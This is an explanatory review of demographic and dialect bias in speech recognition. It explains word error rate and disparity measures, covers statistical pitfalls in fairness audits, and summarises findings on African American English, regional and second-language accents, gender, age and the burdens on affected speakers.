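# Demographic and dialect bias in speech recognition, and whether targeted unlearning can reduce it

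## How does speech recognition work, and how are its errors counted?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, also called a recogniser, converts recorded or live speech into text. It is used in dictation programs, voice assistants, video captions and medical transcription services. Recognisers learn from large collections of recorded speech, and they make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Audits have found gaps by race, accent, age and, less consistently, gender. The usual response is to add speech from the badly served groups to the training data. A less obvious proposal is to take a trained recogniser in which one dialect has too much weight and remove part of that dialect's influence. Removing the influence of chosen training data without training again from scratch is called machine unlearning. Whether it could help depends on what a recogniser contains and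 on what its error figures measure.

### From sound to text

Suppose a speaker takes two seconds to say "she be working late on Tuesdays". A microphone records air pressure, typically 16,000 times a second, so the recogniser receives about 32,000 numbers, called the waveform. Many systems first convert the waveform into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A neural network called the encoder then computes a sequence of representations, which are lists of several hundred numbers or more. There are often about fifty lists for each second of speech. Each layer of the encoder computes new lists from those in the layer below, so each list comes to reflect neighbouring sounds as well as the sound at its own moment.

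The representations hold more than words. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) stress that speech carries its wording, the speaker's identity and the speaker's accent jointly, across the same stretches of time and frequency. Identity or accent therefore can't be removed from a recording as cleanly as a gendered word can be deleted from a written sentence.

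A decoder turns the representations into text, and *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes the main designs. In one, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network assigns a probability to each letter and to a "blank" symbol at every time step. Merging repeated letters and then dropping the blanks gives the text, so the path b, e, blank, e, n reads "been", whereas b, e, e, n becomes "ben". The CTC loss, which training tries to lower, is the negative logarithm of the summed probability of all paths that yield the correct transcript. Because the loss covers all these paths, nobody has to mark where each letter begins in the recording. However, the prediction at one step does not depend on the letters predicted at the others, so engineers often add a separate language model that scores how plausible each candidate word sequence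 is.

In an encoder-decoder model, a second network, the decoder, produces the text one piece at a time, using both the encoder's output and the text produced so far. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, has this design and was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts of uneven quality. The decoder learns which words tend to follow others, so it acts as a built-in language model. Other speech models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, are built on a large language model already trained on vast amounts of writing. A small adapter network converts the encoder's output into a form the language model accepts, and the language model generates the transcript. Strong expectations about word order help with mumbled or noisy speech, but they can also cause a model to output a more common phrase when the speaker used a rarer one.

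Much of a recogniser's training can be done without transcripts. In self-supervised pretraining, used in the model wav2vec 2.0, the training program hides stretches of the encoded audio, and the network has to pick the true content of each stretch from among distractors. Fine-tuning then trains the network on a smaller amount of transcribed speech. Tabrej and colleagues cite a version of wav2vec 2.0, pretrained on 53,000 hours of audio, that needed as little as ten minutes of transcribed speech to do well on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks. The dialects in the training audio can therefore affect the model during both pretraining and fine-tuning, but deleting transcribed recordings changes only the fine-tuning data.

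### Accent and dialect

An accent is a pattern of pronunciation that a group of speakers shares. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. How someone pronounces the vowel in "late" is part of their accent, whereas "She be working" is an example of dialect because it uses "be" according to the grammar of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. Most regional and social varieties differ from the standard in both accent and dialect, though many people speak the standard dialect with a regional accent, as Markl and Lai (2023) point out in *Everyone has an accent*.

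Linguists hold that everyone has an accent, because nobody can speak without pronouncing words in some particular way, and the prestigious way is an accent too. In everyday use, "unaccented" means the variety that a community treats as its default. Markl and Lai found papers from Interspeech, a major speech technology conference, that described speech as "unaccented" or speakers as having "no accent". For *Speaking of accent* (2024), Prinos, Patwari and Power closely read 22 speech recognition papers from 2022. None defined accent or dialect, and more than a quarter presented accent as something that some people lack.

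A study that compares "accented" with "unaccented" speech does not name its baseline. It also obscures that the speech the system recognises well is itself a dialect, whose share of the training speech can exceed its speakers' share of the intended users. Accent also depends on the listener. Prinos and colleagues observe that human transcribers best understand the accents they know, so bias can enter through the transcripts used to train a recogniser.

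### Word error rate

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript, called the reference, using the fewest possible edits, and computes

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose the sentence about Tuesdays comes out as "she been working late Tuesday":

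| Reference | she | be | working | late | on | Tuesdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | she | been | working | late | – | Tuesday |
| Error | | substitution | | | deletion | substitution |

Two substitutions and one deletion in six spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 50%. A lower WER is better, and it can exceed 100% because insertions also count as errors.

WER gives every error the same weight. Dropping the "s" from "Tuesdays" does little harm here, but replacing "be" with "been" changes the meaning. This "be" is habitual "be", an unchanging verb form that marks a habitual action (Martin and Tang, 2020, *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*). The sentence means that she regularly works late on Tuesdays.

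The reference also depends on the transcriber's decisions. If a second recogniser outputs "she is working late on Tuesdays", it has one error in six words against the reference above, or 17%. Had the transcriber "corrected" the speaker's grammar and typed "she is", the same output would score 0%, and a recogniser that output the speaker's actual words would score 17%. Text normalisation, which makes spelling, punctuation, numbers and contractions uniform before scoring, also affects the score. If the reference has "she's working late on Tuesdays" and the output has "she is", the program counts one substitution and one insertion in five words, a WER of 40% even though the only difference is a contraction, unless the normaliser expands contractions first.

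Professional transcribers disagree enough to affect a recogniser's measured error rate. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compares four professional human transcripts and two machine transcripts of the same ten hours of AAE interviews. The human transcripts differed from one another by WERs of roughly 10% to 20%, and the recognisers' own WER moved up or down by 5% depending on which human transcript served as the reference. The largest identified source of disagreement was whether transcribers kept fillers, repetitions and false starts, followed by how they handled dialect grammar. The transcription company Rev, which supplied two of the human transcripts, instructs transcribers in its style guide to follow English grammar conventions while keeping the integrity of what the speaker said. These instructions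 conflict when a speaker uses habitual "be". A WER difference of a few points between speakers of AAE and speakers of a standard variety may therefore partly reflect the transcriber's choices, and a single reference transcript is not enough to determine how much.

### Four measures of disparity

The simplest way to compare two groups is to subtract one WER from the other, which gives the group gap in percentage points. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio instead. With more than two groups, analysts often report the range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest WERs. The worst-group WER is the WER of the group with the highest error rate, reported without comparison to the others.

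These measures can rank systems in different orders. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared nine recognisers on Fair-Speech, a collection of voice commands that Veliche and colleagues introduced in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024). The upper half of this table has the WERs of three of the nine, in per cent, and the lower half applies each measure to them:

| | wav2vec 2.0 large | Whisper-medium | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
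|---|---|---|---|
| Black speakers | 41.59 | 12.42 | 8.45 |
| White speakers | 26.25 | 9.85 | 2.79 |
| Asian speakers | 28.74 | 3.78 | 2.81 |
| Hispanic speakers | 30.17 | 6.24 | 2.93 |
| Black–White difference (points) | 15.34 | 2.57 | 5.66 |
| Black–White ratio | 1.58 | 1.26 | 3.03 |
| Best-to-worst range (points) | 15.34 | 8.64 | 5.66 |
| Worst-group WER | 41.59 | 12.42 | 8.45 |

Qwen3-ASR is the least fair of the three models by the ratio, and the old wav2vec 2.0 model is much better, although it gets two words in five wrong for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR does best on the range and the worst-group WER. Whisper-medium has the smallest gap between Black and White speakers, but only because its best-served group is Asian speakers. Its gap more than triples when Asian speakers are the baseline.

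Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, studied this problem directly. They tested Dutch recognisers on children, teenagers, non-native speakers and older adults, and calculated several performance and bias measures side by side. One family of systems used the Conformer, a common encoder design, with about 430 hours of adult Dutch as training data. The researchers trained it once on the plain recordings and once with augmentation, that is, with extra copies at altered speeds and with parts of the spectrogram masked. They also tested Whisper-small as released. For speech addressed to a machine, the results were:

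| | Conformer, plain | Conformer, augmented | Whisper-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native children, WER % | 48.7 | 38.4 | 54.5 |
| Native teenagers, WER % | 38.6 | 26.4 | 40.6 |
| Non-native teenagers, WER % | 58.2 | 50.5 | 59.3 |
| Non-native adults, WER % | 59.4 | 54.4 | 73.1 |
| Older native adults, WER % | 40.9 | 37.2 | 50.9 |
| Mean gap to best-served group (points) | 13.20 | 18.73 | 18.85 |
| The same gap, relative to that group's WER | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
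| Mean gap to ordinary native adults (points) | 25.46 | 21.48 | 1.58 |

Augmentation helped every group, but both measures that use the best-served group as the baseline got worse, because teenagers improved by 12.2 points and non-native adults by only 5.0. The augmented Conformer is also more accurate than Whisper-small for all five groups but has a higher relative bias. In the last row, Whisper-small appears almost free of bias when ordinary native adults are the baseline, because its WER for those adults was 54.1% on telephone conversations.

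Patel and colleagues recommend breaking results down by group, reporting the median and standard deviation of WER, and measuring bias relative to the best-served group. In their own figures, choosing a system by relative bias alone would mean picking Whisper-small over a system that serves every group better. Relative measures do make gaps comparable between systems with very different error rates, but they should be reported with the group WERs, above all the worst-group WER. This is especially important for unlearning, which could narrow a gap merely by making the better-served group worse off.

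### Chance, repeated speakers and recording conditions

These figures come from samples of speakers, and a sample can show a gap between groups that doesn't exist in the population. Counting utterances instead of speakers makes the sample look larger than it is. If one man in a test set has an unusual voice, a system that gets one of his fifty recordings wrong will tend to get the others wrong too, so they provide much less evidence about men than recordings of fifty different men would.

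Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, used simulation to measure how often the ordinary bootstrap finds a gap between groups when none exists. This method redraws utterances at random from the test set many times, with repetition allowed, and uses the spread of the recalculated results as the margin of uncertainty. The researchers simulated two groups with the same true error rate, each with 5,000 ten-word utterances, and let individual speakers vary. A sound 95% interval should show a false gap about 5% of the time. With 100 speakers in each group and large differences between speakers, the ordinary bootstrap showed one 42.6% of the time. With 500 speakers and smaller differences, the rate was 8.0%.

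A simple fix is to resample whole speakers, keeping all of each speaker's utterances together. Liu and Peng (2019) proposed this kind of block resampling in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*. The interval then reflects how much speakers differ, and it is usually wider. The alternative in the simulation was a regression that models the logarithm of the expected number of errors as the sum of the logarithm of the number of words, a group effect, a random effect for each speaker, and any other factors the analyst wants to hold constant. The regression kept the false alarm rate near 5% throughout.

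The correction changes conclusions on real speech too. With the ordinary bootstrap, men had a significantly lower WER than women on one LibriSpeech test set (40 speakers, ratio 0.86) and a significantly higher WER on the other (33 speakers, ratio 1.34). Once Liu and colleagues modelled speaker effects, the intervals ran from 0.67 to 1.14 and from 0.93 to 1.76. Both include 1, so neither test set establishes a gender gap. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* computes its intervals by resampling utterances, so they are probably too narrow for conclusions about speakers in general.

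How many speakers are enough? Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, advise averaging WER within each speaker before averaging over the group, and give a standard formula for the number n that each group needs:

n > 2(z_α + z_β)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers, and the two z terms depend on the risks of a false alarm and a missed gap that the analyst accepts. For a gap of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15, a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true gap needs about 35 speakers per group. A one-sided test would need 28. Halving the gap quadruples the requirement, to about 140. Recording more utterances from the same people helps only a little, because it makes each person's estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the differences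 between people.

Resampling by speaker can give unstable intervals when there are few speakers. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) used it on an oral-history collection with eight interviewees and cautioned that its interval was unstable. The result can also depend on how much weight each speaker gets. In *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026), a study of speech affected by motor disorders, one way of adapting Qwen3-ASR looked reliably better than another when the researchers pooled all the text from six speakers. When they weighted each speaker equally, the advantage was no longer reliable. The first method did better for five speakers, and the second did better for the sixth, who had contributed little text.

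Resampling cannot correct for differences in how the groups were recorded. The Corpus of Regional African American Language, a major source of AAE speech for these tests, includes interviews recorded in Washington DC on reel-to-reel tape in 1968 and others recorded digitally in 2015–2018. *Considering Performance in the Automated and Manual Coding of Sociolinguistic Variables* warns that the two sets probably differ acoustically. Comparing old tapes from one group with clean recordings from another would measure the effect of recording quality as well as dialect. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) revisited the published racial gaps with this confound in mind in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*.

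Recording quality can also hide a gap between groups. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) adjusted Fair-Speech results for background noise in 34 combinations of model and numerical precision. After the adjustment, the disparity between ethnic groups was larger in all 34, by 15% on average. The adjustment could not account for echo or distortion.

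Other attributes of the speakers can mislead in the same way. In the raw Fair-Speech data, men have about twice the WER of women, a much larger gap than comparable studies find. The men in the collection are also much more likely than the women to be African American. When Herron and colleagues compared only groups that matched on every recorded attribute except gender, the consistent gender gap disappeared. Matching also removed an odd gap between age bands of middle-aged adults. Black speakers still had higher WERs in all three recognisers tested. This raised the average WER of native English speakers, which explained why they had seemed no better served as a whole than non-native speakers.

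Matching on every attribute splits the speakers into ever smaller groups, so the shortage of speakers returns. In the finest breakdown, Whisper performed worst for a Native Hawaiian group, and Herron and colleagues warn that conclusions at this level carry a heightened risk of error. Worst-group WER is especially prone to such error because it is the highest of many uncertain averages. It will often come from a small group with a few unlucky recordings, and a different group may be worst on the next test set.

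## How large are the accuracy gaps between groups of speakers?

The best-known audit of racial gaps in speech recognition dates from 2020. Companies have since changed or replaced the products it tested, so its figures are a reference point and not a measure of current systems. Later audits of other speakers, other accents and newer models still find lower accuracy for speakers of African American English and for people with regional or second-language accents, although the size of the gap depends heavily on the system and the kind of speech. Whether men or women are recognized more accurately varies from one collection of recordings to the next.

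### The 2020 audit of five commercial systems

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The 73 Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language and were interviewed in Washington DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural and almost entirely African American community in North Carolina. The 42 white speakers came from another project, Voices of California, and were interviewed in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County. The researchers extracted passages of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They selected 2,141 passages from each project, totaling 19.8 hours across both, so that the two sets had similar distributions of speaker age, speaker gender and passage length.

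The five systems had an average word error rate (WER) of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a gap of 16 percentage points. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with a WER of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, at 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest average WER, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

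Average WER doesn't show how often a transcript is too inaccurate to use. Koenecke and colleagues treated a transcript with a WER above 50% as unusable. By that standard, 23% of the Black speakers' passages and 1.6% of the white speakers' passages failed. This 14-fold gap is much larger than the gap in average WER, which is just under twofold. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, but anyone who needs to act on a transcript will have some limit on the errors they can accept.

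The gap followed dialect more closely than race. A linguist counted the AAE features of pronunciation and grammar in 150 of the Black speakers' passages and divided by the number of words, which gives a measure called dialect density. One 13-word sentence, ending "but it done changed name", had five features and so a density of 0.38. Density and WER ranked the three sites in the same order:

| Site | Mean dialect density | Median WER, % |
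|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 0.19 | 38 |
| Washington DC | 0.088 | 31 |
| Rochester | 0.047 | 20 |
| Sacramento (white speakers) | not coded | 18 |
| Humboldt County (white speakers) | not coded | 15 |

The systems did almost as well on the Black speakers from Rochester as on the white speakers from Sacramento. Only 13 speakers were from Rochester, so they may not be typical of the city. Dialect density was also higher among Black men (0.13) than among Black women (0.096), which fits the men's higher WER.

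To separate pronunciation from wording, the researchers found 206 short phrases that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, such as "and then a lot of the". WERs were still about twice as high for the Black speakers. Microsoft's were 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers, Apple's were 28% and 12%, and Google's, which had the smallest ratio, were 17% and 11%. Differences in vocabulary did not explain the overall gap either, since 98% to 99% of the words that each group used appeared somewhere in each system's output.

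The companies' own language models were not available, so Koenecke and colleagues used public ones instead. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had an average perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' transcripts and 55 on the white speakers', so the Black speakers' words were easier to predict overall. But sentences with AAE grammar were harder to predict. For example, "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". The researchers concluded that the gap arose mainly in the acoustic models, which relate sound to speech units, probably because they were trained on too little audio from Black speakers.

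The audit's main weakness is that race, region and interview project coincide. All the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California, so part of the gap could reflect regional speech or recording conditions. The test on identical phrases does not remove this problem, because those phrases came from the same recordings. Koenecke and colleagues cite the link between dialect density and WER as evidence that AAE itself was responsible. However, Princeville, which had the highest density, was also the only site recorded on cassette tape. The Washington interviews are better evidence, since they were recorded digitally and still had a median WER of 31%.

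Chance is a smaller concern, even though the published standard errors, half a point or less, appear to treat every passage as independent, which makes them too small. If WER varied between speakers with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference between groups of 73 and 42 speakers would be about 3 points, and the observed gap is five times that.

### Racial gaps in later systems

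A comparison within one region avoids the confound between race and geography. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, used recordings of long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, made to a consistent standard. They chose 16 speakers, two men and two women from each of four groups: African American, white, ChicanX (Mexican American) and Yakama, a Native American people of Washington State. The speakers read word lists in a fixed frame, "write ___ today". The WERs, in per cent, were:

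| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| African American | 9 | 24 | 26 | 21 | 20 |
| Yakama | 12 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| ChicanX | 13 | 24 | 21 | 35 | 23 |

White speakers had the lowest WER on every system, though on IBM's they tied with African American speakers. Because everyone read the same words, grammar and vocabulary cannot explain the differences. Each average comes from only four people, however, so one unusual voice could move it by several points. The rates are also not comparable with those for conversation, where speakers choose their own words and use dialect features more often. The paper appeared in October 2025, but the researchers ran the tests in 2022, so it too describes older products.

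*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, the April 2026 comparison of nine openly available recognisers, found that Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group on Fair-Speech in all nine. In eight of them, the uncertainty intervals for Black and White speakers did not overlap, though these intervals are probably too narrow. The exception was Whisper-large-v3, with a WER of 10.25% for Black speakers and 9.42% for White speakers.

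These error rates are much lower than those of 2020, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the 2020 audit used free conversation and the Fair-Speech participants read from prompts. As everyone read the same sentences, Fair-Speech captures differences in pronunciation and recording but not AAE grammar. LibriSpeech, the usual test of a recogniser, reveals even less about such gaps. It consists of read audiobooks, and all nine models had WERs between 1.5% and 3.5% on it.

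In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested five recognisers on 10,036 utterances of conversational AAE from 223 speakers. Larger or better-trained versions within a model family had a lower average WER, but the extra errors associated with two common AAE features did not consistently shrink. These features were the omission of "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and the reduction of final consonants, as in "tes'" for "test".

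### Regional and second-language accents

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) has the longest series of comparisons. It covers 16 systems released between 2021 and November 2025, including models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, NVIDIA and Alibaba. Each system was tested on eight sets of recordings that none of the developers had used for evaluation. The gap in each set is the WER for the accent with the highest average error minus the WER for a standard accent, either mainstream US or southern British. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*. Some of the latest systems still had gaps of about 10 points on simple scripted sentences and 20 points on unscripted speech.

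The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the Irish English recordings, it widened again with each of the last few releases, returning to the historical average of 9.2 points in the newest system. In the other, the best system for Vietnamese-accented speech still had a gap of 10 points.

Progress was also less secure for the minority accents. Metzger and colleagues took every case in which a later system did worse than an earlier one on a given accent, and averaged the increase in WER:

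| Recordings | Minority accent | Average increase (points) | Increase for the standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, scripted | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
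| ALLSSTAR, hearing test list 1 | Nkore (Uganda) | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing test list 2 | Nkore (Uganda) | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The difference was statistically significant in all eight sets except the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR83. The largest increase was 65 points, between a version of Whisper and MMS, a Meta model built to cover more than a thousand languages. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen topped a public leaderboard with a WER of about 5%, but it was 6.7 points worse than an earlier Whisper version on Cantonese-accented English and 10.1 points worse than another on Nkore-accented English. Developers might not notice such losses, because only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in their technical reports accounted for accent diversity in any way.

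Several choices in this study make the results look worse. It always measures the gap to the worst-served accent, which overstates the gap for a typical one. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap size has to be about 0.5 or stronger to reach significance, so a slow improvement could have gone undetected in the other six sets. Later systems are also not always designed to recognise English better. The jump at MMS reflects its developers' decision to cover many languages as much as any trend in the field. Still, the series rules out the assumption that each new generation will serve these speakers better than the last.

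*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* tested models on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. Whisper-medium had a WER of 13.2% for Indian-accented English, while the larger and newer Whisper-large-v3 had 19.0%, although it was more accurate over the whole collection. Half of Whisper-large-v3's errors on Indian accents were insertions. Of the 495 insertions in 511 recordings, 43% came from loops in which the model repeated a phrase, and about 9% were invented content that changed the meaning. Its insertion rate was 9.6% for Indian accents but below 1% for US and Canadian accents. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had WERs between 4.4% and 8.0% across all six accent groups.

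Accuracy gaps can be wider on degraded audio than on clean recordings. Inserting silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length raised the worst-served accent group's WER under Whisper-small from 3.2 times to 15 times the best-served group's. WER more than quadrupled for African-accented speech but hardly changed for Canadian speech. Background noise raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3% without raising it for Canadian ones. Very severe damage, with 30% of the audio blanked out, narrowed the relative gaps because every group's WER became high.

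Regional accents of first-language speakers are also a problem, though usually a smaller one. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) summarises work by Graham and Roll in which Whisper was more accurate for North American accents than for British or Australian ones, and for native than for non-native speakers. Errors on the English of Newcastle, in north-east England, are closely tied to local dialect features. *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), by Feng, Kudina, Halpern and Scharenborg, compared WERs for Dutch by gender, age, regional accent and non-native speech, and became an influential template for such audits. Studies of this kind have found higher error rates for second-language accents than for regional ones. Feng and colleagues later extended the work to Mandarin and found that differences in pronunciation explained only a fraction of the bias.

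*Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) cites higher WERs for second-language English speakers in commercial services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and in the open model Whisper. Researchers disagree about which second-language speakers fare worst. The 2026 paper examines whether errors rise with the structural distance between English and the speaker's first language, but *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) found no strong evidence of a direct relationship for Whisper and Seamless, a multilingual model from Meta. An audit by DiChristofano and colleagues found that the accuracy of commercial services correlated with the geopolitical standing of speakers' countries of birth, even after they controlled for linguistic factors.

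In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested ZIPA and WhisperIPA, two recognisers that output phonetic symbols instead of ordinary spelling. They counted errors in speech sounds (phonemes) instead of words. On a set of voice commands recorded in the United States, speakers from six regions had similar error rates. Non-native speakers from Latin America had error rates above the overall average, by 5.7 points with ZIPA and 6.3 points with WhisperIPA. Non-native speakers from Asia also did worse than almost every regional group. In a second collection, of English accents from many countries, ZIPA's error rate was 7.4 points higher for Black speakers than for White speakers, but each ethnic group had only 6 to 23 speakers.

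Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Saha and colleagues generated their reference transcriptions automatically from written text, so the references assume standard pronunciation. If a speaker says "tes'" for "test" and the recogniser correctly outputs those three sounds, the scoring program still counts a missing "t". The researchers therefore tried a more lenient score that ignores substitutions between similar sounds. This cut the excess for Latin American speakers to 3.7 and 3.4 points, but it also lowered error rates generally, and the ranking of the groups stayed much the same. The lenient score still penalises dropped sounds, so it does not show how much of the remaining gap is real recognition error.

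### Gender and age

Koenecke and colleagues found higher WERs for men, particularly Black men, but other audits of commercial systems have found higher WERs for women. The 2026 results do not settle the matter. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, the WERs of men and women on Common Voice never differed by more than a factor of 1.12, but on Fair-Speech one model's differed by a factor of 2.42. The paper attributes the larger gap to Fair-Speech's uniform prompts, which might reveal acoustic effects that varied sentences obscure. However, the consistent gender gap disappeared in the matched comparison by Herron and colleagues, which suggests the simpler explanation that the men and women in the collection differ in ethnic make-up.

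Saha and colleagues likewise found that neither men nor women had consistently higher error rates in three of their four collections. In the fourth, which contained speech in African languages, ZIPA's error rate was 6.7 points higher for women. WhisperIPA's was 14.9 points higher for men, but that difference was not significant.

A gender gap in one test can still reflect a real difference in accuracy between the men and women tested. Speakers of one gender may use more dialect features or speak more casually, as the Black men in the 2020 audit appear to have done. But the gap gives little reason to expect one in the same direction on other tests. A developer who tried to remove "male" influence from a recogniser because men did better on one test set could easily make it worse for the group that does worse on the next.

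The evidence on age is clearer for children and teenagers than for adults. Both groups had high WERs in the Dutch tests by Patel and colleagues, and *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* cites work showing that the gap for children persists across Whisper models of different sizes. In the AAE interviews, both phoneme-based recognisers did worse on speakers under 20 than on older speakers. Results among adults vary, and *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* found that the age group recognised least accurately changed with the type of model.

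### A test that found little effect of accent

Not every evaluation finds an accent gap. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave spoken multiple-choice questions to nine audio language models, which answer speech directly instead of transcribing it. The questions were in English, Chinese and Korean, with two or three accents per language and a male and a female voice. Changing the accent or the voice had little effect on the answers. On English questions in their original form, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 80% and 82% for all six combinations of accent (American, British or Indian) and voice. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect, lowering its English scores by up to 4.5 points.

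This is evidence that a modest change of accent need not affect whether a model understands a question, but it is weaker evidence about transcription for real speakers. All the voices were synthetic and came from a single speech generator, with one male and one female voice, so the test did not include the variation found among people who share an accent. None of the English voices spoke AAE. The audio was also easy to transcribe. When the researchers ran every clip through Whisper-large-v3 and a second recogniser, at least one of the two made no errors on 91% of the English clips. In a multiple-choice test, a model can also mishear a word or two and still pick the right option. The result is therefore compatible with large gaps in WER on natural speech, and it suggests that those gaps will matter less in tasks where the gist is enough.

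### What the errors cost speakers

The same WER can mean very different amounts of harm. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, use the term "diversity tax" for the extra burden that recognition failures place on marginalised and atypical speakers. They argue that measuring how much errors change the meaning exposes biases that WER misses. WER also doesn't show when a system lacks support for a language. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that speakers of Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole may get no transcript at all, and without a transcript there is no WER to calculate.

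*Decoding disparities* tested four recognisers on conversations between home-care nurses and their Black and White patients. Amazon's general transcription service was the most accurate, with a mean WER of 59% and a median of 39%. Whisper's median was 84%. Amazon's medical version got 46% of medical names wrong, compared with 61% for the general version. The general service had a WER of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words, such as a patient's short answer to a nurse's question, mostly because it assigned words to the wrong speaker when talk was fast or overlapping. These figures measure how unreliable transcription of clinical conversation can be, but they combine both groups of patients, so they don't measure how much worse it is for Black patients. They also don't establish that anyone received worse care.

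In hiring, the harm is plausible but the evidence is indirect. Koenecke and colleagues warned that employers might use speech recognition to evaluate job interviews and that courts might use it to transcribe proceedings, but they did not measure harm in either setting. Martin and Wright have argued that biased recognition can compound existing discrimination at work and in healthcare. These are reasonable inferences from the error rates. If software scores an interview from a transcript, an applicant whose answers are transcribed badly starts at a disadvantage. But we can't tell from a WER gap alone how many applicants are turned down for this reason, since that depends on how the employer uses the transcript and whether anyone checks it.

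The effects on everyday users are better documented. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, did similar research in four US communities between July 2023 and August 2025, analysing responses from 215 people: 86 mostly Black participants in Atlanta, 61 Black and French Creole participants on the Gulf Coast, 43 mostly Caribbean Hispanic and Black participants in Miami Beach, and 25 mostly Native American participants in Tucson. Slightly more than half (53.5%) reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion when using voice technology.

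When a system failed, 83% repeated themselves. In Atlanta, 58% said they changed how they spoke or code-switched, meaning they switched from their own variety to one the system was more likely to recognise. At the other three sites, where the questionnaire offered more specific options, 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 67% enunciated more. About a quarter of all respondents imitated the voice assistant's way of speaking. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri.

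Many respondents blamed themselves even though they knew the technology was at fault. A Tucson participant reported always wondering what they were doing wrong, while recognising that users were not at fault. An Atlanta participant said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". Self-blame was most common on the Gulf Coast, where participants were also the most likely to accept the failures and keep using the technology.

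About half of the respondents (49.8%), including 20 of the 25 in Tucson, said that one way they responded to failure was to stop using the technology. Liang and Wassink interpret this as abandoning it completely. That is probably too strong for some of them, because all the participants described themselves as regular users of voice technology. Some may have meant that they gave up on a particular task or product.

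The survey has no comparison group. Speakers of mainstream US English also repeat themselves to voice assistants, so the 83% figure does not measure the extra burden of speaking another variety. Participants were volunteers recruited through community centres, universities, advertisements and word of mouth, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part. The accounts of code-switching and self-blame are more informative than the percentages because they describe burdens that error counts miss. If a speaker avoids her own dialect so that a device will work, the recogniser's measured accuracy improves only because she has adapted to it.

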